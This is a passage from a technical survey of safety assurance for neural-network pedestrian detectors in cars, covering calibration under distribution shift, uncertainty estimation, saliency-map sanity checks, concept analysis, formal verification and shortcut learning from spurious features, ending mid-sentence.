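A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by enough, so calibration depends on the required overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) tested detectors on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset for the KI Absicherung project, in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. Faster R-CNN's calibration error was 0.192 with a required IoU of 0.6 and 0.325 with a required IoU of 0.75, although its confidence scores were the same. Kuzucu and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by having the confidence score estimate the overlap itself.

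Calibration can also vary across the image. For one detector, Küppers and colleagues found larger calibration errors near the edges, where a pedestrian stepping into the road may first appear. A correction that uses only the score can't fix this, because it treats a score of 0.8 the same at the edge as in the centre.

Box size causes a similar problem. For SSD, a fast detector, the calibration error across box sizes was 11.4 points. A correction based only on the confidence score reduced it only to 10.7, while one that also used the box's width and height reduced it to 4.7. A team that measured only the overall error could easily have missed the difference.

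Correcting confidence scores cannot help with a missed person, who has no score. Küppers and colleagues calibrate against precision because calibrating against recall would require scores for the missed objects. If a street scene contains 100 pedestrians and a detector returns 50 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated but has missed 55 people.

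### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A low confidence score can come from data uncertainty or model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the input. For example, motion blur may make a distant pedestrian look just like a post, even to a person. More training images of the same quality would not remove this uncertainty, so the car needs a better camera, another sensor or more time. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If its training images included no electric scooters, adding some should help.

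Abrecht and colleagues explain that a single network can estimate data uncertainty if developers train it with a suitable loss, but that estimating model uncertainty requires another source of information. One option is to compare several networks. If two networks each give a shape a 0.5 probability of being a pedestrian, their average is 0.5, and their agreement suggests that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the networks have learned different things, which is a sign of model uncertainty.

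Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, separates the two cases:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i H(p_i)}_{\text{noise in the data}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{ignorance in the model}}$$

The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. In the first, all of it comes from noise. In the second, noise accounts for only 0.08 bits and disagreement for 0.92, so engineers could respond by collecting more images of such shapes.

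These estimates also come from networks, so Abrecht and colleagues warn that they can fail on unfamiliar inputs like any other prediction.

### Recalibrating a finished network

Temperature scaling corrects the scores without retraining the network. Engineers divide all logits by a single temperature, *T*, and choose the value that best fits a separate set of labelled images. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme. For a detector that only distinguishes objects from background, *T* = 1.7 would change the scores in the worked example from 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to about 0.85, 0.66 and 0.53. The ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.016, although the middle group would be slightly underconfident.

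The correction takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't change which class has the highest score, so it can't find a missed pedestrian. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their classification data sets, but the result does not carry over easily to detectors.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested calibration methods on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, using street scenes from Cityscapes. They measured the average gap between a detection's confidence and its overlap with the true object. Plain temperature scaling increased the gap slightly, from 20.3 points to 20.9. Fitting a separate temperature for each class, using only detections with high enough scores, reduced it to 12.7. Platt scaling, which rescales the logits and adds a constant, reduced it to 9.6.

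Isotonic regression did slightly better, at 9.0. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts. In these tests, both methods clearly outperformed more complicated ones that change the training.

Correcting a detector's confidence scores can make them less reliable if the correction is fitted on images from a different data set. On COCO, Deformable DETR had a calibration error of 12.8 points before correction, measured against precision. Kuzucu and colleagues reduced the error to 1.3 by fitting isotonic regression on other COCO images, but fitting it on Objects365 raised the error to 14.2.

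### Calibration after a shift

A well-fitted correction may not work once the car meets different conditions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. Kuzucu and colleagues measured this for Deformable DETR by fitting isotonic regression on ordinary images and testing it on changed ones. The last column combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes into one error from 0 to 100.

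| Test images | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected | Detection error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.0 | 56.8 |
| Cityscapes with simulated fog | 18.5 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Cityscapes with corruptions such as noise | 21.4 | 16.4 | 80.5 |
| COCO | 12.7 | 7.7 | 57.2 |
| Everyday photographs from another collection | 16.4 | 17.2 | 72.0 |

The correction worked well in simulated fog, lost much of its benefit on corrupted images, and was slightly harmful on photographs from another collection. In fog, the confidence values stayed fairly reliable even though the detector became much worse. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore warns that thresholds set on the original data do not guarantee any particular miss rate after the data shifts.

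Refitting the correction for each new condition would require labelled images from that condition. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, calls recalibration without such labels difficult. It adds that poor calibration can undermine methods that adapt a network using its own confident predictions as labels, because confident false detections then become training data.

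Another 2026 comparison, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, suggests that calibration depends on the type of detector. It reports an ECE of at most 0.03 for YOLO-family detectors in every weather condition, but 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night for DETR. YOLO's low ECE may reflect good calibration, but many boxes with scores near zero could also produce it. DETR's ECE is much larger than the 0.13 that Kuzucu and colleagues found for its successor on COCO, so differences in how the two groups measured calibration may explain part of the gap.

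### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Temperature scaling adjusts the scores of one network, so it can't reveal what that network has failed to learn. Monte Carlo dropout is meant to estimate this model uncertainty by varying the network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and developers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, each run on the same image gives a slightly different result. The average serves as the prediction, and the spread indicates the uncertainty. An ensemble uses the average and spread of results from several separately trained networks in the same way.

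Both methods can give a score to some pedestrians whom a single run would miss. If 12 of 20 runs find a pedestrian, the car can treat the detection as doubtful instead of receiving nothing. But the software has to match the boxes that different runs draw around the same person. If no run finds the pedestrian, there is still no score. This can easily happen with an unfamiliar object, because all the variations of the network learned from the same data.

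Running time is a serious obstacle. If a network takes 20 of the 50 milliseconds available per image, ten dropout runs in sequence take 200 milliseconds, and an ensemble of five networks takes 100 milliseconds and needs five times the memory. Engineers can save time by repeating only the last layers. If these take 5 of the 20 milliseconds, ten runs take 15 + 10 × 5 = 65 milliseconds, which is still over the limit. Parallel processing would help, but other functions need the same hardware.

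In his talk on KI Absicherung, Hüger suggests Monte Carlo dropout to address unreliable confidence, either in the car or during development, but gives no results for a detector. Monte Carlo dropout is a Bayesian method, and Küppers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which uncertainty estimates from Bayesian neural networks were biased and needed calibration. The case for using these methods in a car is therefore weak without measurements on the actual detector.

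The extra computing time matters much less during development. At 20 milliseconds per run, a team could run 100 variations on each of 10,000 images in under six hours on one computer, then send the images with the most disagreement to labellers.

### A probability that the road is empty

A planner needs to know whether the space ahead is free, which a detector's list of boxes does not directly show. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tested whether existing networks could predict the probability that an area is free. They placed random rectangles on Cityscapes images and compared the predicted probabilities with how often the rectangles were actually free. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, Faster R-CNN and another detector, CenterNet, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.99, almost the worst possible value.

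Semantic segmentation did better, but its confidence was too low. If a network gives each of the 1,000 pixels in a rectangle a 0.999 probability of being road, treating the pixels as independent gives a probability of only 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%, that the whole rectangle is road. This estimate is too low because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. The segmentation network DeepLabv3+ had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22.

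Riedlinger and colleagues instead train a network to predict a density λ of object centres across the image. The probability that a region *A* contains no centre is

$$P(A \text{ is free}) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right)$$

If the network predicts an average of 0.05 object centres in the region, the probability that the region is free is about 95%. With the DeepLabv3+ architecture, the expected calibration error (ECE) for rectangles of 1,000 pixels fell to 0.003. However, this version counts a region as free even if the front of a car reaches into it, as long as the car's centre lies outside. A second version also predicts the size of each object and requires that no object's bounding box overlap the region. Its ECE was 0.084, which is the more relevant figure for a planner.

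The second version found objects less reliably than Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, with a mean average precision between 49 and 55, depending on the architecture, compared with 59. With DeepLabv3+, it processed 16 images per second instead of 29. It also estimates only data uncertainty. Riedlinger and colleagues suggest adding a Bayesian method for model uncertainty, but ten dropout runs of the whole network would take more than 600 milliseconds per image.

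## Limited inspectability

Even a detector with well-calibrated confidence can miss a pedestrian for reasons nobody can determine. Both Bosch catalogues list this as a safety concern. Opacity itself doesn't cause errors, but engineers who can't trace an error to its cause have little information to help them remove it and can't easily argue that similar errors won't occur elsewhere.

### What safety engineers lose

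Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes. If a car does not brake for a pedestrian, the branches might include a broken camera, a software crash and worn brakes. Engineers divide each branch until they reach causes whose probabilities they can estimate, then combine the probabilities. They can barely divide the branch "the network misses the pedestrian" because, as Willers and colleagues explain, the features a network extracts and their connection to the output are so counterintuitive that engineers can hardly derive a causal relation between image and prediction. They have only a miss rate from tests to estimate this branch's probability.

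Common cause analysis, which looks for a single cause that defeats several safeguards, has the same problem. Suppose two networks check each other and each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If a shared gap in the training data causes a tenth of each network's misses, the joint rate is about 0.11%, eleven times as high. A test with 10,000 pedestrians would probably reveal this, with about 11 joint misses instead of one, but engineers would still have to guess what the gap was.

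Code review doesn't help much. Reviewers can check the code that defines the architecture and training, but the network's response to an image depends on millions of trained parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

Willers and colleagues list grey-box methods as the only mitigation for this concern. They doubt that engineers will be able to turn a network into a white box in the foreseeable future, and they don't expect grey-box methods to allow an analytical safety evaluation. These methods can still make test results more meaningful if developers show that the methods are trustworthy.

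### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the heatmap method that Willers and colleagues give as an example. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that indicate how strongly a learned feature responds at each position. Engineers choose an output score *y*, such as the score for "pedestrian", and calculate how much it would change if the values in feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* rose slightly. The average over all *Z* positions is the weight of that feature map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

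$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to legs and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to kerbs and has a weight of −0.1. At a point where their values are 4 and 1, the heatmap value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. On the kerb, where their values are 0 and 5, the sum is −0.5, and the heatmap value is zero because negative sums are set to zero. If the kerb weight were +0.3, the heatmap value there would be 1.5, and engineers would suspect that the detector relies on the surroundings.

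Such maps are coarse. If the layer has one position for every 32 by 32 pixels, a pedestrian 40 pixels tall covers little more than one position, and the map can't separate the head from the legs. A missed pedestrian is also harder to analyse, because there is no detection to explain. Engineers can compute a map for the pedestrian score at the person's location, but it shows what raised the score, and they want to know why it stayed low.

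### Heatmaps that survive random weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests for this. In the parameter test, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. The map should change if it depends on what the network learned. In the data test, they train the same architecture on images with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps, including Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

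Grad-CAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how the score responds to each pixel. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at a ReLU wherever the unit was inactive, and guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the failing methods as essentially edge detectors. A crisp outline of a pedestrian from such a method shows an engineer where the edges in the image are, and an untrained network would produce a similar outline.

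Later tests found a similar pattern. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) examined layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards over the pixels. The method's map still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network.

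*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task may confound the parameter test by affecting the maps independently of the network. If the only structure in an image is the object to be recognised, maps from a trained and an untrained network could resemble each other for that reason alone. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

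A method that passes has met only a minimum requirement. Engineers could check a heatmap more directly by covering the marked region and measuring how far the score falls. Even then, they would have an explanation for only one image, and they would need many images to support a claim about how the detector generally works.

### Concept analysis

Heatmaps show where a network found evidence, but people have to guess what the evidence was. Concept analysis starts from a concept that people already have, such as "head", and looks for it inside the network. Engineers collect images with and without heads, mark the heads, and record the outputs *a* of one layer. They then fit a weight vector *w* and a threshold *b* so that

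$$w \cdot a > b$$

holds where there is a head and fails elsewhere. The vector *w* is the direction in the layer that represents the concept. The network itself does not change.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose outputs are (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two heads and (1, 3) and (0, 2) for two other regions. Projecting these outputs onto the direction *w* = (1, −1) gives 2 for both heads and −2 for the other regions, so *w* separates them perfectly. This shows only that the layer contains the information. To find out whether the network uses it, engineers calculate how the pedestrian score changes along *w*. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in either output, the change along *w* is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the layer distinguishes heads from the other regions but the score does not depend on that distinction.

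Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, tried the approach on a small traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy, looking for the digits on speed-limit signs. The concept detector had to examine windows of 3 by 4 positions because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. For the digit 3, the best version reached an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.473 with the digit's true area over ten runs.

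This score depended heavily on how Schwalbe and Schels fitted the vector. The best version started from weights pretrained on a simpler task, and without pretraining the same method reached only 0.094. A low score may therefore mean that the network lacks the concept or that the engineers fitted the vector badly. Schwalbe and Schels could also set over half of the vector's entries to zero without making the results worse, so relatively few units seem to matter.

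*Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) adapts the approach to large object detectors and to parts of objects, such as eyes. Schwalbe used the concept vectors to check whether a detector represents the concepts that matter for its task and ignores those that shouldn't matter, such as a person's size. She also used the concepts to build simpler stand-in models that people can read as logical rules.

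A monitor can also use concept vectors to check the detector's output against common sense, such as Schwalbe's rule that a head implies a person. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, and one common definition sets the truth of "if A, then B" to the smaller of 1 and 1 − A + B. If the concept vector gives a region 0.9 for "head" and the detector gives it 0.2 for "person", the rule is only 0.3 true, and the monitor could raise an alarm. Schwalbe (2022) reports that such rules uncovered a substantial number of errors during operation. They are useful for finding missed pedestrians, which have no confidence score to check. But the monitor relies on the same network as the detector, so it will probably also miss people whose heads the network does not represent.

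Schwalbe and Schels also propose splitting a network at layers where engineers can identify concepts. One part might find heads and legs, and another might combine them into people. They could then test each part separately and add another level to the fault tree.

### Networks built to be interpretable

Concept analysis examines a finished network. Feifel, in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation defended at Oldenburg in December 2025, changes the architecture and the training instead. One of his detectors stores four vectors called prototypes. It converts each image region into a vector of features *z* and calculates the squared distance to each prototype *x*:

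$$d = \sum_k (z_k - x_k)^2$$

The pedestrian score depends on the distances to the prototypes. Training pulls the centres of pedestrians towards them and pushes the background away. A second detector uses vectors for head, torso, arm and leg, which it learns from images with labelled body parts.

Feifel compares both with ordinary detectors that use the same type of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The table gives the share of clearly visible pedestrians each detector missed, averaged over settings that allow different numbers of ghost detections (boxes unrelated to any real person).

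| Detector | Test images | Missed, near the car | Missed, farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cityscapes | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| With prototypes | Cityscapes | 0.16% | 3.66% |
| Ordinary, with body parts | Artificial | 2.71% | 1.95% |
| With body-part vectors | Artificial | 2.44% | 1.69% |

Feifel concludes that interpretability does not necessarily reduce performance. The results support this, but they don't show that interpretability improves detection. With a different backbone, the detector with body-part vectors did slightly worse than the ordinary one at both distances. At a fixed rate of 0.1 ghost detections per image, it missed 2.06% of the nearby pedestrians instead of 2.26%, a difference of about four people out of 2,083. Feifel also used these metrics on the validation images to decide which version of each network to keep, so the absolute miss rates are probably somewhat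 optimistic.

The prototypes were hard to interpret. When Feifel looked at the five pedestrians closest to each prototype, he could hardly tell what distinguished the groups. The body-part vectors avoid this problem because people chose their meanings in advance. Feifel scored how well they separate each body part from the background, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the strictest version of this measure, the new detector scored 0.91 and the ordinary one −0.19. Changing the brightness or saturation did not affect the score, but changing the hue lowered it by 0.11.

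Feifel argues that prototype networks could restore some of the traceability that DO-178C, an aviation standard, requires of software. Under the standard, developers trace each requirement down to the source code and back. With a prototype network, they can link a requirement to the prototypes and to the part of the loss that shapes them. However, the body-part network is only partly interpretable. The distances to the prototypes explain why it labelled a region as a leg, but the bounding boxes come from a separate prediction, which simple rules compare with the body parts.

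### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can supply some of the evidence that inspection can't by proving properties of a network, though it doesn't explain how the network works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a typical task as a network, a set of permitted inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. For example, the inputs might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.01 per pixel value, and the condition might be that the predicted class stays the same. A tool either proves the condition for every permitted input, finds a counterexample, or stops without a result.

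The leading tools start with the same kind of bounds that certify robustness. If these are too loose, the tools divide the problem into cases. For example, a tool can describe a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3 exactly by considering negative and positive inputs separately. But 50 such units have 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, about a quadrillion, so a tool succeeds only if its bounds rule out most of them early. The winner in both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors.

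In 2020, Sämann and colleagues judged that such proofs did not scale. The competition has since included tasks for VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters. That is more than five times as many as ResNet-50 has, the backbone of several pedestrian detectors that Feifel lists, but far fewer than the 1.1 billion of the largest DINOv2 model. Inclusion in the competition does not mean that tools solve every task. Parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty, because small changes to a larger input have more ways to add up. VGG-16 takes about 150,000 input values, while a full Cityscapes image has 6.3 million.

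For larger networks, some tools relax the guarantee. NNV, for example, has a method that scales better but provides only probabilistic guarantees, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). This brings verification closer to statistical testing.

Even a complete proof covers only the images in its specification. In the competition, each of the 100 tasks could take at most 3.6 minutes. At that rate, a team could attempt proofs for the images close to each of 10,000 photographs in 25 days on one machine, but the results would not cover the next photograph. The team can't prove that the detector finds every pedestrian without a specification of every image that contains one.

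Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues therefore accept counterexamples that violate the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but don't use them to reject another tool's proof. Compressing a network for use in a car changes it much more than rounding does, so a proof for the original does not carry over. The 2026 competition introduced a specification language that can describe several networks at once. Engineers could use it to ask whether the original and compressed versions always agree within a set of inputs.

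### Whether a safety case needs explanation

Schwalbe and Schels claim that a safety case requires evidence that a network's internal structure is sensible, because the space of possible images is complex. They call a structure sensible if experts consider it useful or necessary for the task. A network that reads speed signs, for example, must be able to tell digits apart. Their view is most persuasive for conditions that nobody has tested. If engineers know that a pedestrian detector relies on heads and legs, they have a reason to expect it to work in front of an unfamiliar building, but if it relies on pavements, they have a reason to distrust its good test score. Feifel adds that developers can't eliminate an error whose cause they don't know.

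One argument for relying on testing is that a safety case has to establish how the car behaves, and tests measure this directly. If a detector finds all of 299 randomly chosen pedestrians, that result supports a detection rate above 99%, regardless of how the network works internally. Examiners also license human drivers without examining how their brains work. Explanations of a network's decisions are indirect evidence and can easily mislead, as guided backpropagation shows. Feifel himself notes that existing safety standards do not require interpretability. On this view, a team should spend its money on better test data and independent sensors.

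Testing is weakest when the permitted failure rate is very low or the conditions change. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in a million pedestrians, a team needs about three million independent examples without a miss, and it must repeat the test after every update. Explanation methods such as heatmaps and concept vectors can't fill this gap alone because they don't yield a failure rate, but they can direct testing towards likely weaknesses.

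In one experiment, Feifel trained detectors only on artificial images and tested them on real streets from Cityscapes. The detector with body-part vectors missed 9.98% of the clearly visible pedestrians near the car, compared with 11.74% for the ordinary one. It also marked body parts more accurately, with a mean IoU of 60% versus 48%. Further training with unlabelled real images reduced the body-part detector's misses to 3.09%, but an ordinary detector trained on labelled real images missed only 0.24%. The understandable features did transfer better to real images, as advocates of explanation would expect, but representative training data made a much larger difference.

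## Reliance on spurious features

A pedestrian detector might recognise people partly by the pavement under their feet. Pavement is a spurious feature because it often appears with pedestrians but is not part of what makes someone a pedestrian. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which exist only when a model bases its decisions on those correlations.

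Some of these correlations exist in the world. Water birds usually appear in front of water, and pedestrians usually walk on pavements. Others come from the way people collect data, as when one photographer took and signed most of the pictures of one class. A larger random sample would weaken the signature's link to the class, but it would still show most pedestrians on pavements.

### How a detector learns the pavement

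A network trained to detect pedestrians can reduce its training loss by using the pavement as a cue, because training picks up correlations rather than causes. Suppose 60% of the indistinct upright shapes on pavements are people, but only 5% of those on the carriageway are. A network that takes the surface into account will then have a lower average loss than one that ignores it.

The following detector is invented, and so are its numbers. It calculates a score from two features and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero:

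$$s = 4P + 2K - 3$$

*P* measures how clearly a person is visible, from 0 to 1. *K* is 1 on pavement and 0 on the carriageway.

| What the camera records | Score on pavement | Score on carriageway |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible person (*P* = 1) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Indistinct person (*P* = 0.3) | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Nobody (*P* = 0) | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The detector finds everyone on the pavement and raises no false alarms. On the carriageway, where people are most likely to be in the car's path, it misses everyone who is indistinct. If half of all pedestrians are indistinct, it misses 15 people in a test set with 970 on pavements and 30 on the carriageway, a recall of 98.5%. Its recall falls to 85% on a street where 30% of people walk on the carriageway, and to 50% on a country road without pavements.

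The average test score does not show this because the test set has the same mixture of places as the training set. If the labels record where each person stood, the team can calculate recall for the carriageway alone. Fifteen misses out of 30 would be alarming even though the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%). But someone has to think of splitting the results this way, and the data need to include people who are not on pavements. If all 1,000 people were on pavements, recall would be 100%, and no analysis of the scores would reveal the shortcut.

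### Two networks with the same score

A second detector that ignores the surface and misses 1.5% of pedestrians wherever they are would also have a recall of 98.5% on the test set, so the team could not use that score to choose between the two. Among 1,000 people on the carriageway, however, the second detector would miss 15 and the first would miss 500.

A training problem is underspecified when the data and the training objective don't determine which of many equally good networks training will produce. Abrecht and colleagues include underspecification in their concern about mismatches between intended, specified and actual behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies were almost equally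 accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones.

A team can use the same method as a check. If several copies of a detector have equal test scores but very different recall on the carriageway, the training data do not determine that behaviour. Copies that agree may still all have learned the same shortcut.

### Texture, a guitar and a watermark

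*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. The experiment used computer-altered images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a common network trained on ordinary photographs, did so only 22% of the time.

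The preference for texture over shape depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in the training photographs with those of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for telling the classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of cases.

*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* (2025) disputes the conclusion that ImageNet-trained networks rely mainly on texture, because a forced choice between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network needs either one. Suppressing one cue at a time showed that the networks depended mostly on local shape, such as small pieces of outline. A pedestrian detector that relies on small vertical contours could still confuse a leg with a post.

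Detectors can rely on context. In an example that Abrecht and colleagues cite from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, a detector mistook a monkey for a person after someone pasted a guitar over it. The guitars in the training images were presumably mostly in people's hands. One picture shows that the error can happen but not how often. The guitar also covers part of the monkey, so a careful test would paste a neutral object of the same size in the same place for comparison. For a car, the more dangerous error is missing a person who lacks the usual surroundings or accessories.

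The watermark case comes from Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), *Analyzing Classifiers*, which Sämann and colleagues cite as evidence that experts can find model errors by examining heatmaps. A classifier seemed to recognise horses well, but its heatmaps highlighted a copyright notice at the edge of the picture. A 2019 follow-up, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures had this notice, and that pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". The shortcut had improved the test score because the test pictures came from the same source and contained the same notices.

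That classifier was an older type with hand-designed features, but deep networks can have the same problem. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) cites a study in which heatmaps revealed spurious features in networks trained on X-ray images.

### Shortcuts in street scenes

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) measured how much semantic segmentation depends on context by removing selected objects from images and comparing a network's output before and after. The network's recognition of pavements depended heavily on cars being present, so a vehicle using such a network may misjudge a street with no parked cars. The method needs no access to the network's parameters, so a team could also use it on a purchased component.

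*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduces a vehicle recognition benchmark of artificial images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, each shown in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. In this type of test, groups of classes appear with particular groups of backgrounds during training, and the pairings change at test time. For example, a network might train on pickup trucks only in rural and off-road scenes and then have to recognise them in town.

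Most standard methods for reducing shortcuts failed almost completely on this benchmark. The only existing method that avoided this was given the exact outline of each vehicle. Real driving data usually contain at least a few pickup trucks in town, so these results probably exaggerate the problem on the road. But they show that a method that works well on other benchmarks can still fail to protect a vehicle classifier.

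### Large pretrained models

Broader training data would probably break many accidental correlations. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues also found that more accurate image classifiers tended to rely less on backgrounds. But deliberately chosen backgrounds could still make classifiers fail on up to 88% of the images.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) repeated the shape-and-texture test with vision-language models, which combine a large pretrained image network with a language model. These models chose shape more often than their image networks did alone, but they kept part of the networks' bias towards texture. Prompt instructions could push them towards texture more easily than towards shape.

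So pretraining seems to reduce shortcuts without removing them. Neither experiment involves a pedestrian detector. A team that adapts a pretrained model to driving also adds training data, which has its own correlations. Even if the pretrained layers represent people and pavements separately, the layers the team trains on top can combine them as the invented detector does, with a weight of 2 on the pavement.

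### Where the lists put the problem

Lists of safety concerns classify spurious features differently, which leads engineers towards different remedies. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* treats them as a separate concern, called "incorrect internal logic", and gives the example of a network that predicts pedestrians below all traffic lights because of a bias in the data.

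| List | Where spurious features fall | Mitigation that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe and co-authors (2020) | Incorrect internal logic | Check which features the network represents and how it combines them |
| Sämann and colleagues | Explainability, and plausibility if the output is impossible | Have experts examine heatmaps; check the output |
| Willers and colleagues | No entry; closest to incomprehensible behaviour and unrepresentative data | Grey-box methods; better data collection |
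| Abrecht and colleagues | Brittleness, data bias and misalignment | Change the context in test images; balance the data; compare networks that score the same |

Only Schwalbe et al. derive requirements directly from this weakness. They require the network to represent the relevant features and to reason correctly about them. The hypothetical detector meets the first requirement, because it has a feature for people, but fails the second. For the other lists, the last column is based on their descriptions of the broader entries.

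The cause-and-effect chain in the SOTIF standard partly explains why lists of safety concerns place shortcuts differently. In that chain, the correlation in the data is the safety concern, the learned reliance on it is the functional insufficiency, a pedestrian on the carriageway is the triggering condition, and the missed detection is the output insufficiency. Abrecht and colleagues organise their list by origin, so a shortcut has no single place in it, because it can originate in the data or in the training process. Schwalbe's entry describes the functional insufficiency.

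A team that classifies the guitar example as brittleness may test its detector with noise, blur and rain. These changes don't move pedestrians from the pavement to the carriageway, so the detector could pass every test while still relying on location. A team that looks only for data bias would probably count pedestrians by location and find too few on the carriageway, but it wouldn't know whether the network had learned to depend on this pattern. The merged list from KI Absicherung has no entry for incorrect logic, so its users have to combine several other entries to cover it.

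### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. The team in the example would have to repeat each of the 30 people on carriageways about 32 times to make carriageway pedestrians as common as those on pavements, and the network might memorise those 30 people. Recording more people on carriageways is better, but staging such scenes in traffic is dangerous.

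Engineers can make counterfactual images of people on the carriageway without putting anyone in danger. They cut a person out of one image and paste them onto the carriageway in another, or move a rendered person while leaving everything else unchanged. Pasting can create a new shortcut if only the people on the carriageway have sharp cut-out edges. Engineers should therefore paste people onto pavements too, so that the edges do not correlate with location. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind altered training images may need their own analysis.

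Shetty and colleagues found that training on images with objects removed improved results in unusual contexts without worsening them on regular images. On the 2026 vehicle benchmark, swapping backgrounds using a small learned detector performed nearly as well as the method given exact outlines. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* attributes most of the remaining gap to errors in separating vehicle from background. Developers of driving systems may have an advantage because segmentation labels and rendering programs already provide the outlines.

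*Autoencoder based approach for the mitigation of spurious correlations* (2024) notes that most work on mitigating spurious correlations is about classifying whole images. Its method for object detection marks regions that may contain spurious correlations, fills them with other content, and merges the resulting bounding boxes. But all such methods need some way of identifying the suspicious feature. For example, a team will not create images of people away from pavements if it never considers that its detector may rely on pavements to recognise people.

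Rebalancing can also make the detector miss more people on pavements. The pavement helped it find indistinct people, and without that cue some of them may look just like posts. The team would have to compare the gain on the carriageway with the loss on pavements, weighting each by how dangerous a miss is there.

### Changing what the network uses

Another option is to change the training objective. One possible loss penalises the share of the network's heatmap *H* that lies outside the labelled boxes:

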